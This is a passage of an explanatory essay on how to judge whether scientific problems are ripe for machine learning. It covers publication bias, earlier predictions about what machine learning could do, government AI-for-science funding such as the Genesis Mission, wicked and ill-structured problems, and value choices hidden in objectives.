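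Researchers who do try and fail often don't publish the result. McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of articles on solving such equations with machine learning and found 232 whose abstracts mention results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

They found further evidence in articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that specialists know is much slower than standard solvers at this task. In a random sample of 60 such articles, only five abstracts compared the method's speed or the computation it needed with a standard solver's. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 made such a comparison in the abstract. This doesn't prove that researchers hid bad results, since some may have had other reasons for using the method, but such a large gap is hard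 to explain otherwise.

### Predictions made in advance

A prediction published before the result avoids much of this trouble. In April 2020, about seven months before AlphaFold 2's results came out, Kohli (2020) called protein structure "a perfect application for AI" in Scientific American's *AI Will Help Scientists Ask More Powerful Questions*.

Kohli's reasons were that biologists had relatively large sets of known structures and that researchers could measure progress. He didn't cite the size of the search space. The article also mentions that AlphaFold had already won CASP in 2018, so he was predicting further progress for a project he oversaw that was already in the lead. He gave no probability or deadline. His prediction is better evidence than a statement made after 2020, but he took little risk in making it.

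Silver and Hassabis took a greater risk of being wrong in 2017, when they listed problems that might suit AlphaGo's techniques. Protein folding became a clear success, although AlphaFold 2 used quite different techniques. The results for materials are still in dispute.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell give the most detailed advance test in *What can machine learning do?* (2017). They list eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning, which summarize a 21-item rubric. They were thinking mainly of jobs, but much of the list applies to science.

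| Criterion in 2017 | How it has held up |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Weakened: a conversation has no single right reply |
| Large sets of input–output pairs exist, or people can create them | Held up well: ordinary text supplies the pairs for a language model |
| Clear feedback, goals and metrics | Held up in most of the scientific cases, less well in conversation |
| No long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense | Overturned |
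| No need for a detailed explanation | Weakened: language models write explanations, which may not match how they reached the answer |
| Tolerance for error, and no need for provably correct answers | Overturned where a program can check answers, as in Lean |
| The pattern doesn't change quickly | Held up: AIFS lost skill when its starting data changed |
| No dexterity, physical skill or mobility | The twelve problems don't test this |

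The criterion about reasoning has held up worst. The gold-medal results at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and OpenAI's proof of the 9/4 bound both required long arguments that drew on a lot of mathematical knowledge.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had limited their claim to "the currently dominant ML paradigm", by which they meant learning from labelled examples. They also made an exception for Go and chess, because a computer can simulate those games perfectly and so collect millions of examples. A director who ignored those qualifications in 2022 would have applied the list to methods it wasn't written for.

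They also made a good prediction about creative work. They expected machines to take over more design tasks where people can specify the goal and a program can evaluate each solution automatically. Their example was software that had designed a heat exchanger, but the description also fits AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve well, which were developed years later.

They were much less successful with conversation. In *Machine Learning Will Change Jobs*, a Carnegie Mellon University news release (Spice, 2017), Mitchell says that jobs involving human-to-human interaction "can't be automated". The 2017 article did suggest that a simple chatbot could learn which answers lead to sales, so they hadn't entirely dismissed automating conversation.

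Seven years later, Mitchell told Smith (2024), in the interview *AI and the Future of Work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell*, that he and Brynjolfsson had never predicted intelligent conversations with computers by 2024 and had been too optimistic about self-driving cars. Because these mistakes were in opposite directions, a director couldn't have corrected for both by shifting every estimate the same way. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), written by a committee that the two chaired, describes "great uncertainty" about which AI capabilities will appear and when.

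The rubric was still useful. In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) extended it to 23 statements and had online workers use them to rate 2,069 work activities on a five-point scale. They warned that the rubric covered fairly near-term opportunities and would need updating as the technology changed.

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), people and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. Across 750 occupations, these ratings had a positive, statistically significant association with the scores from the earlier rubric. But animal scientists had the second-lowest suitability of any occupation in 2018, and five years later the human raters put them among the five most exposed. Both studies measure opinions about what machines could do, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a record of what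 people actually used machines for.

### Which tests are necessary, and which only help

Weather forecasting and SHA-256 show that a vast search space is neither necessary nor sufficient for machine learning to succeed. It is a helpful sign when it means that existing methods leave most of the good candidates unexamined.

Whether a problem needs a clear objective depends on which objective one means. Every success in the table had a training objective that a computer could calculate, and machine learning can hardly begin without one. An agreed measure of what people want from the result helps a great deal, as the dispute over scores in gene perturbation shows, but it isn't necessary, since language models learned to hold conversations without one.

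Having data or a simulator comes closest to being a necessary condition, since every success had at least one of them. Having enough data is still unproven as a test, because nobody in these cases wrote down beforehand how much would be enough. A team can make this testable by fitting a learning curve and recording its prediction before collecting more data.

When answers are easy to check, research moves faster and false claims are easier to catch. But machine learning succeeded at conversation even though people had to judge the replies, so easy checking isn't necessary either. Maximum independent set clearly passes all four tests, so passing all of them doesn't look sufficient for success, unless Schuetz and colleagues turn out to be right about dense networks.

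None of the four tests covers how good the existing method is. The problem with maximum independent set and fluid equations seems to have been that the networks had to beat methods that mathematicians and engineers had spent decades improving. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that funding agencies pay scientists to set challenge problems that standard methods can't solve or can solve only very tediously. They also want each problem to have verifiable answers, and scientists to agree that solving it would be valuable.

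That advice would have ruled out weather forecasting, as would Kohli's condition that traditional methods must be unlikely to succeed. A less drastic option is to have a specialist tune the best existing method before the project starts and measure its speed at the accuracy people need. If a standard solver is already fast enough on a coarser grid, the institute can spend its money on another problem.

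## How governments and funders decide which fields are ready

A government that pays for AI in science makes the director's choice on a larger scale, because it has to choose between whole fields. The documents that explain these choices often run together three separate judgements:

- data readiness: researchers can find, understand and use the field's data;
- problem readiness: a program could learn to produce answers, and somebody could check them;
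- national priority: the country wants the problem solved.

A field can have one of these without the others. Anyone can generate perfectly documented data on SHA-256, but nobody has learned to invert it. The tokamak team had few suitable records, yet its problem was ready because the team had a good simulator.

### The American list of challenges

The largest programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to research across the US government. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 challenges "of national importance" that he judged to have "potential to be addressed through the Mission". The list had to cover six fields, including fusion, semiconductors and quantum information science. The order doesn't define "potential" or require the Secretary to rank the challenges.

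The Department of Energy published 26 challenges in February 2026, according to *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (Nuclear News, 2026). By July more than 15 agencies had joined. The expanded list, the department's *Genesis Mission*, has 33 challenges, each with a section headed "Justification". Most of these sections describe what the agencies own or do well rather than why a program could learn the answer. The entry on particle accelerators cites the department's many facilities and "extensive operational data". The entry on chronic disease begins, "Success requires assets no single agency holds."

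The scope of one challenge also seems to have widened to match the agencies involved. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, the February version, had an entry on constructing and operating buildings. The expanded list cites the Department of Transportation's expertise, and the same entry also covers roads, bridges and ports. Machine learning may well help with bridges, but the entry gives no evidence that bridge problems became riper for it between February and July.

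Some entries set targets. The target for nuclear power is to at least double the speed of deployment and cut operating costs by more than half. A target like this makes success easier to judge, but it doesn't show that it is likely.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that the department should choose fewer than 26 areas and give them concrete goals that outsiders can measure. It pointed out that the Manhattan Project, which the order compares the mission to, had one goal. The department's list has since grown by seven areas.

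Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission and companies another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But by late November 2026, Congress had not passed a budget for the coming year, and both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

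### British priorities and checklists for data

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* directs up to £137 million to five areas: advanced materials, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies. The criterion is national priority, since the document ties these areas to the country's industrial strategy as "frontier industries and technologies". UKRI, the main public research funder, plans to invest in the same five areas.

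Other documents assess only data readiness. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* warn that many datasets "lack sufficient metadata" (descriptions of what the data contain and where they came from). The International Science Council's *Data and AI for Science* (2025) has a section on making scientific data "AI-ready".

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs Bridge2AI, a programme that creates new biomedical datasets. *AI-readiness for Biomedical Data* (Clark, Caufield and colleagues, 2024) sets out the criteria used by the programme's researchers. A dataset should be easy to find and reuse, have a recorded origin, come with a description of its contents and biases, and meet ethical standards. It should also be explainable, sustainable and in a form that computers can process. A team can check all these properties of a dataset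 without saying what it wants to predict.

Such checklists prevent a lot of wasted work, but a dataset can pass every item and still contain too few independent examples. Tahoe-100M, for example, covers 379 drugs, and better documentation would not increase that number.

### Criteria for the problem itself

The National Academies' *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024), the proceedings of a workshop of invited speakers, comes closer to addressing problem readiness. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI advised that a good challenge needs "clear, automated metrics," graduated levels of passing, and plenty of time for teams to prepare and compete.

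He was drawing on his experience with a 2015 contest, in which his institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of a school science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. None of the 170 teams scored above 60%. By 2023 he considered the exam largely solved. The contest had a clear measure of success from the start, but the methods of 2015 weren't good enough. A funder can therefore use criteria like his to identify a well-posed problem, but not to predict when it will be solved.

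The climate scientist Tapio Schneider described climate modeling as a field that has abundant data but still isn't ready. Weather forecasters use observations of the atmosphere effectively, he said, but climate models generally don't use such data. He also listed noise, missing values and a shortage of labels among the obstacles to using AI in science.

The speakers gave their own opinions, and the workshop neither ranked fields nor awarded money. The Department of Energy has since tied funding to a test of problem readiness. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), a Phase I project gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and the team must provide a "quantitative assessment" of whether its use of AI is on course to produce a transformative capability. After six months, or nine with an extension, the department decides whether the team may compete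 for a Phase II award, which it expected to be worth $6 million to $15 million over three years. It expects only a small fraction of teams to advance.

Small trials can save funders a lot of money. Suppose a funder has ten proposals that would each cost $10 million at full scale, and only one would work. Funding all ten would cost $100 million. Trials of all ten at $625,000 each would cost $6.25 million. If the good proposal and one bad one pass, funding both at full scale would cost another $20 million, for a total of about $26 million.

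| Assessment | Who judged | Written criterion | What it mainly measures | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission list | Energy department, White House and other agencies | "National importance" and "potential to be addressed" | National priority | More than $5 billion from agencies |
| UK strategy | Government | Fit with the industrial strategy | National priority | Up to £137 million |
| Bridge2AI | Researchers in an NIH programme | Origin, description, ethics and so on | Data readiness | NIH pays for new datasets |
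| National Academies workshop | Invited speakers | "Clear, automated metrics", graduated levels | Problem readiness | None |
| Genesis Phase I | Energy department | "Quantitative assessment" of what AI adds | Problem readiness | $500,000 to $750,000 a team |

Projects enter the Phase I trial through an ordinary competition between proposals. *The Genesis Mission* (2026), a set of slides for applicants, ranks scientific merit and impact first among the Department of Energy's criteria, followed by methods and feasibility, the team, and cost. The first call drew more than 5,000 submissions, according to *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects, with 168 led by universities and 87 by national laboratories, as MeriTalk reported in *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The largest, for nuclear energy, is worth $60 million,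 four times the top of the range the department had estimated.

The Phase I trial has probably not screened out any teams yet. In October the department gave $159 million to 12 Phase II projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. But teams that believed they had already met the Phase I goals could apply directly to Phase II, and those applications were due in May, before the department announced any Phase I awards. The Phase I teams chosen in July won't be reviewed until they have worked for at least six months. Reviewers therefore chose the October winners by judging their earlier work, and results from the trial will start to arrive in 2027.

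### Two challenges from the same list

Among the challenges on the Genesis list, running particle accelerators better looks likely to pass the ripeness tests, while finding the root causes of chronic disease in children looks likely to fail them.

An accelerator uses magnets to steer and focus a beam of particles, and operators adjust many settings until the beam is right. If ten magnets each have 20 useful settings, there are 20^10 combinations, or about 10^13. Testing them all at one per minute would take about 19 million years.

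| Test | Tuning an accelerator | Causes of childhood disease |
|---|---|---|
| Input, output and score | Instrument readings in, magnet settings out, scored on beam quality and tuning time | Genes and exposures in, causes out, with no agreed score |
| Structure to learn | Likely, since similar settings usually give similar beams | Some, since related chemicals often act alike |
| Right objective | Yes, if the score also penalises lost particles | Doubtful, since predicting an illness doesn't explain it |
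| Data or simulator | Operating records and physics simulators | Scattered health records, little safety data on most chemicals |
| Cost of a check | Minutes of machine time | Years of following children, or laboratory tests that stand in for them |

The main doubt about accelerators is whether the data cover enough conditions. Operating records mostly show normal running, but according to the list, small disturbances in a beam can cascade into major problems. A team could test its simulator by replaying past runs, as the tokamak researchers could. It should also compare its program with skilled operators and standard optimisation software. One of the October awards went to Northeastern University for an assistant that helps tune a machine for separating rare isotopes. The assistant is meant to free hundreds of research hours a year, which the laboratory can count.

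This verdict covers only tuning. The same entry includes the hope that AI will improve the design of new accelerators, where the final check on a design is to build it.

By the list's own account, nobody has brought together the environmental, biological and health evidence on chronic disease at scale. The list also mentions tens of thousands of chemicals in commercial use. 20,000 chemicals would form about 200 million possible pairs, before accounting for the dose or the child's age.

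More records would help with that, but not with the objective. Families near busy roads might also tend to have a certain cheap flooring. A model could then predict asthma accurately from the flooring even if traffic fumes were the cause. It would score well on new children from the same towns, but replacing the floors wouldn't help them. Researchers can't identify the cause by deliberately exposing children to chemicals. The list includes causal-inference methods, which try to separate causes from coincidences, but these depend on assumptions that the data often can't confirm.

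The list also proposes automated laboratories that would screen chemicals for biological effects, and this part of the challenge is much riper. Predicting a screen's result from a chemical's structure has a clear input, output and score, and a laboratory can check the prediction quickly. A funder could pay for this work now without promising to find the causes of autism or diabetes, since harm to cells in a dish is only a proxy for harm to a child.

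### Paying to make a field ripe

If a field fails a ripeness test, researchers have good reason not to start training a model, but funders may be able to use the result to decide what to buy. Britain is spending £8 million on OpenBind, a consortium that will measure the structures of proteins with small molecules attached, which are the data a program needs to learn how drugs bind. The money supports a national mission to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030, according to techUK's *UK Government launches AI for Science Strategy*. Because the target stops just before clinical trials, the slowest check, researchers could meet it without producing a drug that works in patients.

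In the United States, one of the October awards pays the University of California San Diego to expand a database of RNA structures to five times its current size. How much this will help depends on the learning curve. Five times as much data removes 55% of the error that more data can remove if the curve's exponent b is 0.5, but only 15% if b is 0.1. The team can estimate b from the existing database before adding any new structures.

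Philanthropic funders don't have to make use of an agency's archives, so they can start from what a field lacks. In its guide, Renaissance Philanthropy encourages donors to pay for shared tasks and scores. In December 2024 it launched the AI for Math Fund with the trading firm XTX Markets, which pays for datasets and software tools as well as research. Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up teams to build scientific tools, publishes a Gap Map that lists obstacles in science and the tools or data that might remove them.

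A funder may pay for a large dataset from which nobody learns much. This risk is lower when scientists would want the data anyway. Biologists used the Protein Data Bank for decades before AlphaFold, so the archive would have been worth having even if machine learning had failed. A dataset that is useful only for training one kind of model is much riskier, so a funder might begin by paying for a tenth of it.

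### Whether money follows the data

Funders may also narrow science by favouring fields that already have data. NASA's challenge on the Genesis list is to make discoveries from an existing archive of more than 150 petabytes, which NASA describes as a way to expand the return on generations of investment. That is reasonable, since the data have already been paid for, but researchers can use the archive only to study questions that its instruments happened to record data about.

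In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 41.3 million natural science papers, using a language model to identify those that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 4.6% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. The researchers conclude that AI draws work towards the areas with the most data.

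The study can't show how much of this narrowing AI caused. Scientists in data-rich areas find it easier to adopt AI, so some narrowing would appear even if nobody changed topic. The 4.6% difference is also fairly small, and the study measured publications, not grants. But the worry is plausible because the rewards to individual scientists are large, and a young researcher who sees colleagues gaining citations has a good reason to follow them.

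Readiness trials could add to the pressure to choose fields that produce results quickly. A team that tunes accelerators can show a measured improvement in six months, while a team that has to grow plants for two seasons can't. The Department of Energy allows a three-month extension for experiments, which helps only a little. A funder could set aside part of its budget for important fields that lack only data, and judge those projects by whether they produce it rather than by how well a model performs.

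### Whether anyone checks the old assessments

None of these bodies appears to have published a comparison of its earlier judgements of readiness with what happened afterwards. The executive order requires a yearly report on outcomes, including "measurable scientific advances", and a yearly review of the list of challenges. It doesn't require the department to estimate in advance how likely each challenge is to succeed, so there would be no forecasts to check against the results. The progress report for the mission's first anniversary, as *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* describes it, focuses on budgets, partners and computing. Those figures measure effort rather than scientific results, though it is too early for most results.

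In Britain, a parliamentary committee asked DSIT, the science department, how it would measure success in priority areas including AI. The committee also raised private investment and growth, but the department could not tell from either whether it had picked fields where machine learning could work.

The Department of Energy's laboratories have an older assessment they could score. In 2019 they held a series of meetings with more than 1,000 scientists and engineers. The resulting report, *AI for Science* (Stevens, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), set out what AI might achieve in each field over the following decade. More than half of that decade has passed, so people who had no part in the report could check which of the possibilities it described have led to a learned system that beats the existing method, and which fields have made no progress.

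## Problems without an agreed objective

A team can often fix a bad objective, as DeepMind's weather researchers and CASP's organisers did. But some problems still lack a clear, agreed objective after careful work. People may recognise a good answer without being able to define what makes it good, or they may each know exactly what they want but disagree with one another. AI safety researchers call tasks without clear, agreed criteria "fuzzy" and tasks with them "crisp".

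Examples of good answers can make up for a missing definition of the objective but not for a disagreement about it, so a funder needs to know which problem it has. It can test for this by showing two experts the same 20 pairs of outputs, asking each separately which output in each pair is better, and repeating the exercise two weeks later. If each expert makes the same choice as before on 18 pairs, and they agree with each other on 17, they share a standard that nobody has written down. If they are just as consistent but agree with each other on only 11, about as many as guessing would give, they probably have different standards. An expert who can't repeat her own choices may have no settled standard.

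Two articles from 1973 still shape how people think about problems without an agreed objective. One gives an optimistic account of what programs could do with these problems, and the other argues that the methods of science are bound to fail on them.

### How an architect gives a problem structure

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, collected six conditions that people had proposed for calling a problem well structured:

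1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between.
3. It can represent every move that it might make or consider.
4. It can represent any knowledge it picks up along the way.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's model of what each action does is completely accurate.
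6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

The first condition requires an objective and a verifier, and the fifth requires a perfect simulator, so the list resembles Hassabis's but is much stricter. Simon argued that even chess does not meet it. A best move exists in principle, but no computer can work it out, so a program has to choose the move with the highest approximate score, and that move may lose the game. Go fails for the same reason, yet AlphaGo Zero plays it better than any human. A problem can therefore be ill structured by this standard and still suit machine learning.

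Designing a house is much further from the ideal. The architect starts with no test for a finished design and no list of possible designs, since a house could be a dome or an A-frame, and its materials could include camel hides or ice. The client supplies a few requirements and a budget, which Simon expects the architect to multiply by 1.5 or 2. Drawings and models also don't fully predict how the real building will turn out, including whether its roof will leak, as Frank Lloyd Wright's often did.

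The architect makes progress by splitting the house into parts. The house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs utilities, and the utilities include heating. Once the architect turns to heating, the requirements become definite. Simon supposes that the house must stay at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. If it has 2,000 square feet of wall, and each square foot loses 0.1 BTU (a unit of heat) an hour for each degree of difference, the heating has to replace

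2,000 × 0.1 × 75 = 15,000 BTU an hour.

Anyone can check that answer. But if the architect later replaces 400 square feet of wall with glass that loses heat ten times as fast, the loss rises to 42,000 BTU an hour and the heating system is far too small. Simon warned that solving one part of a design often undoes the solution to another in this way, and that designers forget requirements they had met earlier. He described the task as well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

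He concluded that no sharp boundary separates the two kinds of problem. Most problems start out ill structured and become well structured as somebody prepares them for a solver. He saw no reason to think that AI would need an entirely new kind of mechanism to do this. It would need a problem solver that works on one part at a time, and a memory that keeps supplying new requirements and options. He thought the main thing missing from the programs of his day was a very large memory of that kind.

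Simon plausibly sketched such a program, but he had not built one that could design a house. His best evidence that the process works came from human organisations. He quoted a 1923 account of how the Royal Navy designed a battleship, in which some 14 departments each worked on a part, such as the engines or the guns. When their requirements clashed, they met to agree on compromises, and a board approved the result. The architect also has a client who can choose between a bigger window and a smaller heating bill. Simon's process needs somebody with the authority to settle such conflicts, and in many public problems the people affected don't accept that anybody has that authority.

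### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called the problems that science usually deals with "tame" and the problems of social policy "wicked", meaning hard to pin down rather than evil. The ten properties they listed for wicked problems fall into three groups.

| Group | Property | Consequence for a program that maximises a score |
|---|---|---|
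| What the problem is | No definitive formulation | No fixed input and output |
| | Essentially unique | Past cases may be poor training data |
| | A symptom of another problem | People dispute where the task begins and ends |
| | Several explanations, each suggesting a different remedy | Choosing an explanation already rules out some answers |
| What counts as solved | No stopping rule | No score at which the work is finished |
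| | Answers are good or bad, not true or false | The score depends on who is judging |
| | No immediate or final test | Consequences may keep appearing for years |
| What planners can try | Every attempt has lasting effects | No repeatable trials |
| | No list of possible solutions or permitted steps | No defined search space |
| | Planners are responsible for the harm they do | A failed experiment is hard to justify |

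Street crime shows how the properties in the first group combine. Someone who blames it on too few police will want to hire more officers, and someone who blames it on a lack of jobs will want to create some. Anyone who builds a program to predict the effect of hiring officers has already accepted the first explanation, however accurate the predictions are.

Three of the properties seem to remove something that any optimiser needs. The least serious is the lack of a stopping rule. Planners stop when they run out of time or money, and machine-learning teams often do too. Forecasters have reduced the error of ten-day weather forecasts even though nobody knows the lowest error possible.

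Not having a list of possible solutions was probably a bigger obstacle in 1973 than it is now. AlphaEvolve searches through computer programs that nobody could list in advance. A language model can likewise draft any number of housing policies, but scoring them is harder.

The lack of repeatable trials is much harder to overcome. AlphaGo Zero could lose 100,000 games without harming anyone, but a city can't build a motorway through a neighbourhood to test whether residents like it and then undo the damage. A simulator would help only if it could predict how residents would react.

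The dispute over who should judge is even harder to resolve. Rittel and Webber argue that a society whose members hold many different values has no "undisputable public good" and no objective definition of equity. More trials would show how a motorway affects house prices and journey times, but not how to weigh one person's shorter journey against another's quieter street.

### Whether the category is too loose

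Chan and Xiang (2022) still call the idea of wicked problems "seminal" in *Fifty years after the wicked-problems conception*, an editorial in a planning journal. But the ten properties describe very different things, and Rittel and Webber did not say how many a problem must have, or how strongly, to count as wicked.

Designing a house, Simon's example of an ill-structured problem, has at least half the properties of a wicked problem. It has no definitive formulation or list of possible designs, the design could always be improved, people will judge the result good or bad, and the owner can't easily rebuild it. Yet architects regularly finish houses. Drug development also has costly trials and consequences that appear late, but patients and doctors broadly agree that a drug should cure people without harming them. If "wicked" covers a house, a drug and a dispute over immigration, a funder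 can't learn much from the label about what machine learning could do.

The political scientists Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe argued in 2019 that policy analysts should drop the category of wicked problems and look at how far apart the people involved are. This approach is easier to act on and fits better with Simon's view that structure comes in degrees. A director who hears that a problem is wicked can ask which of the ten properties it has. A simulator might make up for missing trials, but people who disagree about the score need to negotiate.

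### Kind and wicked learning environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from a problem with a clear objective. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He believed the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction. His predictions were always right because he was spreading typhoid with his hands.

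A learning environment is kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful, as it is in Go, and wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Rittel and Webber used "wicked" differently. Diagnosing typhoid is a tame problem in their sense, because whether a patient has it is a question of fact, but the doctor was learning in a wicked environment. A program trained on his records would have treated his method as reliable, and more records would only have reinforced the error.

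Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which somebody learns with the setting in which they use what they have learned. In their main example, a manager chooses job applicants with a test and hires only those who score above 10. The comparison can go wrong in several ways:

- The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed.
- The people hired get excellent mentors, so they do well partly for reasons that have nothing to do with the test.
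- The local university lowers its admission standards, so the strongest kind of applicant no longer applies, and the manager doesn't notice.
- The manager judges applicants by something unrelated to the job, such as their looks.

Random noise is separate from wickedness. Prediction can be harder in a kind environment with a lot of noise than in a mildly wicked one, but more data helps only with the noise.

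One remedy is to create better feedback. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people who watched a simulation produce outcomes one at a time judged quite accurately probabilities that people usually get wrong. A company could also hire 20 low-scoring applicants at random and give them the same mentors as everyone else. It could learn from their results whether the test works, which it could not learn from another ten years of ordinary hiring records.

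In a wicked environment, experts may have learned from misleading feedback, and a program trained to imitate them will copy their mistakes. Two experts who agree on 17 of 20 pairs may have trained in the same hospital and share the same false belief. Their agreement shows that they have a common standard, but the team needs outside evidence to tell whether that standard is any good.

### How far these arguments limit machine learning

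Rittel and Webber make a strong case against using a program that maximises one fixed score on such problems, but their argument does not rule out all machine learning. Whoever wrote the score has already decided what the objective should be, so the program may find a solution that does very well on an objective half the people affected would not have chosen.

The lack of an agreed objective is less of a problem for a program that learns from people's judgements. Nobody has written a formula for a good reply in a conversation, but people often agree on which of two replies is better, and developers can train a language model on those choices instead.

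It can't make up for a missing agreement, and sometimes no score could. Suppose three equally large groups rank three ways of slowing an epidemic:

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close schools | Close restaurants | Close neither |
| 2 | Close restaurants | Close neither | Close schools |
| 3 | Close neither | Close schools | Close restaurants |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer closing schools to closing restaurants. Groups 1 and 2 prefer closing restaurants to closing neither, and groups 2 and 3 prefer closing neither to closing schools. To match the majority each time, a score would have to rank schools above restaurants, restaurants above neither, and neither above schools, which is impossible. Every person has a clear and consistent ranking, so collecting more judgements wouldn't help. Voting theorists have known about this problem, called Condorcet's paradox,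 since the 18th century.

Averaging judgements can also lose what was valuable in them. Govindan Rangarajan, the director of the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), raised this problem in a conversation with Hassabis, published as IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026). He was discussing scientific taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing. He thought that training on human feedback "tends to average things out", and suggested that a language model might instead learn as an apprentice to one outstanding scientist. That could work in physics, where experiments eventually show whose taste was good, but in public policy it would mean adopting one person's values.

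A program might also help people restate a problem. It could propose several explanations of street crime and list the evidence that would distinguish them, or point out who loses under each plan. Simon's architect does much the same, and this work doesn't need a fixed score. It is uncertain how well machines can do it. At the same event in February 2026, Hassabis called taste "probably the hardest thing in science", and probably the hardest for machines to mimic. He said that researchers need taste to ask the right question, and that machines would have to experiment actively to acquire it.

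Hassabis would test for full general intelligence by training a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. This would test the ability to restate a problem, but in a field where astronomers could later check the answer by observing an eclipse. There is no comparable observation to confirm a new way of framing homelessness.

Simon identified the last gap in the argument, which is that a problem with no agreed objective can contain parts that have one. Policy analysts call the work of finding these parts problem structuring. Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* treats it as a set of systematic procedures that analysts can learn.

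### Splitting a pandemic decision into parts

Suppose a city with 100,000 pupils has to decide whether to close its schools for six weeks during a pandemic. No program can find the best policy, because the council hasn't agreed on what makes one policy better than another. But several parts of the decision have checkable answers.

| Part of the decision | Type | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How many people will be in hospital in two weeks? | Prediction | Wait two weeks and count |
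| How many deaths would closing schools prevent? | Cause and effect | Compare similar districts, with care |
| How much do pupils learn at home? | Measurement | Test them |
| Which timetable keeps the most pupils apart in a given building? | Optimisation | Simulate it |
| How much lost teaching is worth accepting to prevent a death? | Value choice | Debate and vote |
| Should the old or the young bear more of the cost? | Value choice | Debate and vote |

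The first question suits machine learning best, because it has a clear score and a new blind test every week. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American researchers collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and scored them this way.

The second question is much harder because the learning environment is wicked. If the council closes the schools, nobody will see what would have happened if they had stayed open. Frightened parents may keep their children at home anyway, so infections might have fallen even without the closure. The city could reopen some schools two weeks early, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest, but infections that spread between schools would make the effect of reopening harder to measure.

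Better predictions can sometimes make a disagreement about values irrelevant. Suppose a council is deciding whether to close its schools for six weeks to prevent deaths, and its 100,000 pupils would lose 600,000 pupil-weeks of teaching. One councillor would accept the loss of up to 1,000 pupil-weeks to prevent a death, and another would accept up to 5,000. Both would therefore support closure if they expected it to prevent at least 600 deaths, and both would oppose it if they expected it to prevent fewer than 120.

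| Deaths prevented | Pupil-weeks lost per death prevented | First councillor | Second councillor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,000 | Keep open | Keep open |
| 200 | 3,000 | Keep open | Close |
| 800 | 750 | Close | Close |

The councillors disagree only if closing the schools would prevent between 120 and 600 deaths. If the current estimate ranges from 50 to 1,000, a better model could well narrow it to a range outside 120 to 600 and end the argument. If the estimate ranges from 180 to 220, no improvement in the model will help, and the council should spend its time on the trade-off.

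A score that looks technical can contain a value choice. Suppose a city has enough vaccine for only one group. Vaccinating older residents would prevent 100 deaths among people with about 8 years left to live, saving about 800 years of life. Vaccinating younger workers would prevent 30 deaths among people with about 40 years left, saving about 1,200. A program that minimises deaths will choose the older group, and one that maximises years of life saved will choose the younger. Both programs can work perfectly, and an engineer may have picked between them without realising that the choice was political.

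The council could therefore ask for the results under several scores and the point at which the recommendation changes. In the vaccine example, the choice changes when vaccinating the younger workers would prevent 20 deaths instead of 30, because both plans then save 800 years of life. Below 20, both scores favour the older residents, so the council would not need to choose between the scores.

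## Whether general pretrained models make the tests obsolete

Hassabis's conditions describe programs built for a single problem. AlphaFold learned about proteins from protein data, so the same approach would fail in a field that has no data. A large language model has already been trained on much of what people have written about chemistry, statistics and programming. Developers can turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools that let it search the literature, write a simulator, run it and fix its own code over many steps. A director might therefore wonder whether to skip the tests and give all five problems to an agent.

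| Test | What happens to it with a general model |
|---|---|
| Restating the question | Moves: the model accepts plain words, but somebody has to spell out the assumptions behind them |
| Size of the search space | Vanishes: it no longer separates one problem from another |
| Structure to learn | Stays, but a small experiment is a poorer guide to it |
| Clear objective | Stays wherever the model improves its answers by trial and error |
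| Data or simulator | Moves: the evidence can come from anywhere in the public record |
| Cheap check | Stays, and matters more as candidates become easier to produce |

### Mathematics without a purpose-built system

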